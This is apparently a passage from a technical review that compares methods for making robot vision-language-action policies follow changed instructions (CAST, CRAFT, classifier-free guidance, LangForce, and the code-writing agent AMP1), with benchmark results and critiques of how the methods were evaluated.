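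Human judges rated about 70% of the new navigation instructions as correct. A common fault was a generated movement that would probably have caused a collision.

The evaluation includes over 600 real navigation trials, in which a wheeled robot followed instructions such as "move along the wall on the left", and 120 manipulation trials. In both settings, CAST raised success by 27 points, roughly doubling that of a policy trained without the added instructions. In manipulation, the two policies did about equally well when the intended object was the only plausible target, and the gain appeared when other objects were present. This suggests that CAST improved the choice of task without harming the robot's basic skill.

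The navigation tests used 27 instructions in three real environments, so they also partly meet the fourth condition. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from having alternative instructions for the same image and how much came from having more training examples. A control policy trained on the same number of extra examples, but without conflicting instructions for the same image, would separate the two effects.

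CRAFT, a skill-alignment method by Yang and colleagues, reuses recorded movements instead of generating new ones. It divides a task into skills such as "pick the yellow cube" and "place on the green plate", and trains the model to represent the current skill separately from the visual situation. A skill's representation should work in any recording of that skill.

Suppose the recording shows a yellow cube going onto a yellow plate, and the changed instruction asks for the green plate. The change doesn't affect how the robot picks up the cube, so the recorded movement remains the correct answer for that stage. For the placing stage, CRAFT combines the skill representation from the changed instruction with the visual situation from another recording, in which the robot placed something on the green plate. The model must predict the movement in that second recording. This teaches it what "green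 plate" requires without a demonstration of the yellow cube going onto the green plate.

The table shows success on the four trained combinations, then on the 12 new ones.

| Method | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning of all parameters | 100.0 / 8.4% | 100.0 / 2.8% | 98.8 / 1.1% |
| Counterfactual action guidance, best setting | 96.3 / 66.5% | 50.5 / 6.8% | 88.7 / 4.9% |
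| CRAFT | 99.0 / 84.2% | 94.0 / 64.3% | 99.0 / 72.1% |

π0's 50.5% is not a loss caused by guidance, because the version of π0 that did best with guidance on the new combinations had scored only 48.2% on the trained ones to begin with. The choice of ordinary fine-tuning also matters. When Yang and colleagues updated only a small set of added parameters in π0.5's image-and-text model, success on the new combinations rose from 8.4% to 46.3% without any remedy. The fairest estimate of CRAFT's gain for π0.5 is therefore about 38 points, not 76.

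When the task had a third step, pressing a coloured button, CRAFT achieved success rates between 31.9% and 62.6% on new combinations, while ordinary fine-tuning of all parameters reached at most 1.1%. On a real arm with π0.5, CRAFT succeeded in 43 of 60 trials of new combinations and ordinary fine-tuning in 9. Each method succeeded in 19 of 20 trials of trained combinations.

CRAFT thus greatly increases faithful outcomes with little loss on the training tasks, but it doesn't fully meet the fourth condition. Its changed instructions contain exactly the combinations used in the test, so the policy has already processed those requests in training, though without demonstrations of them. A stricter test would leave some combinations out of the changed instructions as well as the demonstrations. Yang and colleagues also chose the best of several saved versions by their test scores. They did this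 for every method, so it is unlikely to explain differences this large.

CRAFT also requires that all tasks follow the same sequence of operations and that the demonstrations include every skill. It couldn't teach a robot to pick up an object if no demonstration shows the robot doing so.

### Remedies in scenes that already require the instruction

Guo and colleagues tried four remedies on RoboFollow's attributes scene, where 16 tasks start from the same picture. The remedies were a stronger image-and-text model (Qwen3-VL), joint training on robot data and questions about pictures, LangForce, and classifier-free guidance, the image-generation technique that inspired counterfactual action guidance.

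The next table gives Intent Scores for the trained tasks (L0), a changed layout (L1), changed wording (L2) and both changes (L3). Qwen-GR00T combines the stronger model with a movement generator like GR00T's.

| Policy | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.6% | 75.7% | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| π0.5, guidance at 1.2 | 55.9% | 50.4% | 31.2% | 31.2% |
| π0.5, guidance at 1.5 | 43.6% | 37.8% | 28.6% | 24.6% |
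| Qwen-GR00T | 67.9% | 6.3% | 31.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-GR00T, general picture questions | 60.1% | 3.5% | 26.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen-GR00T, questions about this scene | 68.2% | 0.0% | 21.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-GR00T, both kinds of question | 66.6% | 2.9% | 30.8% | 0.0% |
| LangForce | 65.1% | 6.3% | 18.6% | 0.0% |

Qwen3-VL answered 19 of 20 questions about the scene correctly, while the fine-tuned π0.5 got only three right. Yet the robot policy built on Qwen3-VL scored lower than π0.5 at every level, so being able to describe a scene didn't make the policy act on the right object. The policies also differ in how they generate movements and in their earlier training, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two image-and-text models.

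LangForce is best compared with Qwen-GR00T, the design it builds on. Guo and colleagues describe its effect as marginal, but it scored 12.5 points lower with changed wording and 14.8 points lower with both changes. This doesn't contradict the vegetable results, which came from requests used in training. LangForce is meant to stop a policy from inferring its task from the image, but no policy could do that in this scene. A policy that treats each sentence as a label for a movement has a different problem, and strengthening the link between sentence and movement could make that problem worse.

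Guidance lowered π0.5's scores at every level, including on the trained tasks. Guo and colleagues suggest that in a scene with many possible tasks, a policy without an instruction has to guess which one to do, so the difference between its predictions with and without the instruction is mostly noise. The training could also have lowered the scores. When Fang and colleagues randomly removed instructions during fine-tuning and took both predictions from the resulting π0.5, its faithful success on CF-Spatial fell from 24.4% to 3.7%. Running Guo and colleagues' guided policy at a scale of 1, where guidance has no effect, would help distinguish these explanations.

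All the policies in the table trained on only 800 demonstrations from one scene. Qwen-GR00T and LangForce hadn't fully learned even the trained tasks, so their low scores elsewhere partly reflect poor learning. These remedies failed in this set-up, but the results don't show that they would fail with more varied data, as Guo and colleagues also acknowledge. None of the remedies added new layouts to the training data, the change that the earlier results on lookup policies most clearly suggest.

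### Agents that control the robot through code

A general-purpose language model can also control a robot without fine-tuning on demonstrations. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes AMP1, software that lets such a model write and run code to read the cameras and move the arm. The model checks the result after each action and revises its plan. It has never learned from robot demonstrations to associate a particular scene with one task, so the vision shortcut has no obvious way to develop.

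AMP1 was tested on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark closely related to the swap test. LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues' altered version of LIBERO, moves the objects or changes the task. Over 3,000 episodes, AMP1 with the model Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 95.2%, compared with 34.9% for a fine-tuned π0.5. On the Goal suite with changed tasks, it succeeded in 91.4%. In nearly all of its failures on that suite, the agent stopped because it judged the task complete. A human review suggested that its interpretation of the instruction was often reasonable but did not match the success predicate, for example about which side of the stove is the front. Policies trained on LIBERO's demonstrations can learn such conventions from them.

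Wording also had little effect on AMP1's success rate. On RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks, AMP1 succeeded in 85.6% of episodes with the standard instructions and 84.0% with vague ones, while π0.5 dropped from 28.0% to 15.2%. On a real arm, Bagherieh and colleagues asked the robot to put every tool except the hammer in a bin. AMP1, this time with Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in all nine trials and π0.5 in three, partly because π0.5 sometimes picked up the hammer. AMP1 is much slower, averaging 280 seconds per successful real trial compared with 62 for π0.5.

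These success rates strongly suggest that AMP1 acts on changed instructions, but they depend on both understanding and physical skill. The language-following rate in *MESA* measures understanding more specifically. By that measure too, a general-purpose model did much better than a fine-tuned π0.5 with unfamiliar kinds of object.

A biased outcome is harder to define for an agent that has no training task in the scene. A tester can instead record whether the agent does a feasible task other than the one requested, and can add empty and impossible requests. Unlike OpenVLA-OFT, a language model can reply in words, so it should be marked correct if it responds to an empty request by asking what the user wants, or to a request for milk that isn't there by saying the milk is missing.
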